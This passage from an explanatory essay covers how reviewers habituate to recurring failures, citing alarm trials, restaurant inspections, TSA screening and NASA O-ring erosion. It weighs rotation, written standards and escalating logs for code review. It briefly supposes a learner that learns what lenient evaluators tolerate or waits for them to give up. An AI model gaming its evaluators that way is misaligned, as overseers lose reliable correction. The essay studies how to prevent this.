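With fewer alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls, and the upper confidence limit was just below 2.00. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 and the limit 3.68, so the trial couldn't rule out an unacceptable increase. Many wards also didn't keep to their assigned level. Those told to reduce alarms were within the target range in only 22 of 45 monthly checks. The trial supports a cautious reduction, but it didn't test whether nurses became more responsive to the remaining alarms.

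Removing false warnings can't reduce the number of warnings about a missing input check if every one of them is correct. A company can still cut other warnings that take up reviewers' attention, or let a classifier handle routine approvals, as Claude Code does. But the best way to reduce repeated correct warnings is to fix their cause.

### Rotating evaluators

A new evaluator hasn't seen the failure before and so hasn't habituated to it. The most relevant evidence comes from restaurant inspections in Florida. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) compared what inspectors reported on first and later visits to the same restaurant. After adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness, they found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit.

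Jin and Lee attribute the difference mainly to closer attention on a first visit. The restaurant evidence is closer to a recurring failure than the airport evidence, because the same inspector returns to the same restaurant, where many of the problems are probably the same as before. But the result counts all violations together, so it doesn't show that inspectors stopped reporting a particular problem they had already reported, as habituation to that problem would predict. A returning inspector might also go easier on an owner they have come to know, or check less because they think they already know where the problems are.

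Rotation within a shift mainly addresses fatigue. Airport officers who leave the X-ray screen after 20 minutes get some rest, but they later return to the same kinds of image. Recovery from habituation depends more on how long a reviewer goes without seeing a colleague's recurring mistake, and the studies of warnings suggest that one night restores only part of the lost response.

Rotation also fails when the new evaluator inherits the old one's tolerance, which can happen through written justifications like those NASA produced for O-ring damage. Evaluators differ in strictness, so changing them can accidentally raise or lower the standard. A learner that gets a strict evaluator one month and a lenient one the next may learn more about what each evaluator tolerates than about the mistake.

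### Written standards and reference examples

An evaluator who judges by comparison with recent cases will become more lenient if those cases get worse. A written standard, particularly one with examples, gives the evaluator a comparison that doesn't change. The software company might keep three pieces of code with missing checks, each with an agreed severity and a short explanation, and show the most similar one beside every new case.

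Telling people to be consistent probably isn't enough. In the dot experiments by Levari and colleagues, people's idea of blue shifted even when they were warned about the effect or paid to be consistent, though they had to keep the standard in their heads, with no reference dot. Effron's finding that people who judged by reason showed no moral repetition effect is more encouraging. But neither study tested written examples, so the case for them rests mostly on how they are expected to work.

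Words alone leave a lot of room for interpretation. Johnson, Almanza and Nelson (2014), in *Factors That Influence Whether Health Inspectors Write Down Violations on Inspection Reports*, cite a finding that more and less experienced inspectors associated different amounts of risk with words such as "soiled", "dirty" and "filthy". A rule that reviewers must reject "serious" omissions would have the same problem. An example of an omission to reject is harder to reinterpret, because the reviewer can see whether the new case is at least as bad.

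The company can also use reference examples to measure drift. Every few months, it could mix some code of known severity into a reviewer's ordinary work and compare the new ratings with the agreed ones. The code should be new to the reviewer, since people judge familiar wrongdoing slightly more leniently anyway.

A fixed standard can't help with a failure that the reviewer never notices. It can also go out of date, so the organisation needs a way to change it, but people who have grown used to a failure could then relax the standard to allow it. NASA's accepted range for O-ring erosion was also a written standard, and it reflected the tolerance for erosion that had built up. A company could reduce this risk by requiring anyone who relaxes a standard to name a new fact that justifies the change, and by not accepting "it has happened before without harm" as such a fact.

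### A log that raises the response

The last remedy makes the response to a failure stronger each time it recurs, when it would usually get weaker. Every confirmed failure goes into a log, and the number of earlier entries sets the minimum response. After the first missing check, the junior colleague might get a note. After the second, the colleague has to write an automatic test for the fault. After the third, a second person reviews all of the colleague's code, and after the fifth, the colleague can't submit any code until a manager has found out why the mistake keeps happening.

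The reviewer no longer has to remember the earlier cases or feel as strongly about the fifth as about the first. A high enough minimum penalty also makes it pointless for a learner to wait until its evaluator gives up.

Airport security has a partial version of this. GAO reports that TSA officers who identified too few inserted images in a month had to take further training, and that those who failed a covert test had to stop doing that task until they retrained. Here the officer is the learner, and a missed threat is the failure. But the monthly rule depends on a total score and doesn't treat a repeat of the same miss more severely. The benefit is also unmeasured, because the TSA had not evaluated how its training affected operational results. Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row, which is closer to true escalation, but the effect on users' decisions is also unknown.

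A log protects the response to failures that reviewers catch, but they still have to notice them. If escalation requires three entries and reviewers catch 80% of missing checks, it takes an average of 3.75 failures (3 ÷ 0.8) to trigger it. If their catch rate has dropped to 20%, it takes an average of 15. Escalation would then be slowest where habituation was worst, unless an automatic check or a second reviewer also adds entries.

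A reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of sound code will make about four false objections in 200 sound submissions, enough to put a careful colleague under extra review, so only confirmed failures should count toward that decision. Someone also has to decide whether two failures are of the same kind. If one missing check is logged under "login" and the next under "payments", each looks like the first of its kind.

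People can also undermine a log by not using it. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no data on inserted images in the 2013 fiscal year, partly because of new equipment. Reviewers may be reluctant to record a fifth failure if they think the consequence is too harsh. An automatic consequence does little if a manager can cancel it every time, as NASA did with the shuttle's launch constraint. Logging each waiver and requiring someone more senior to approve the next one would partly guard against this.

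### What a fresh evaluator doesn't know

Rotating evaluators keeps them responsive, but it can also leave each new evaluator unaware that a failure is recurring. A reviewer who finds a missing check may send the colleague responsible a friendly note, not knowing that 19 earlier reviewers did the same. Each reviewer responded reasonably to what they saw, but the response never became firmer as the failure recurred.

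The earlier example of a fading objection shows the trade-off. Suppose a reviewer's objection weakens by a tenth with each repeat, each new reviewer starts at full strength, and no one passes on any information. In a long series of failures, a reviewer can recognise every failure except the first one they see as a repeat:

| Failures each reviewer sees | Average strength of objection | Failures recognised as repeats |
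|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 82% | 80% |
| 20 | 44% | 95% |

With these invented numbers, changing reviewers after about five failures is a reasonable compromise. If the response faded more slowly, or recovered between failures, the company could keep each reviewer longer.

A log eases the trade-off because a new reviewer can use it to learn about failures they never saw. But the reviewer may also pick up the old tolerance from it, for example by reading that a predecessor approved the last six missing checks and concluding that missing checks are acceptable. It would probably be safer for the new reviewer to judge how serious a failure is before seeing how often it has occurred and how the colleague was told to fix it. The reviewer can then respond more strongly if the count is high, but earlier approvals can't weaken the response.
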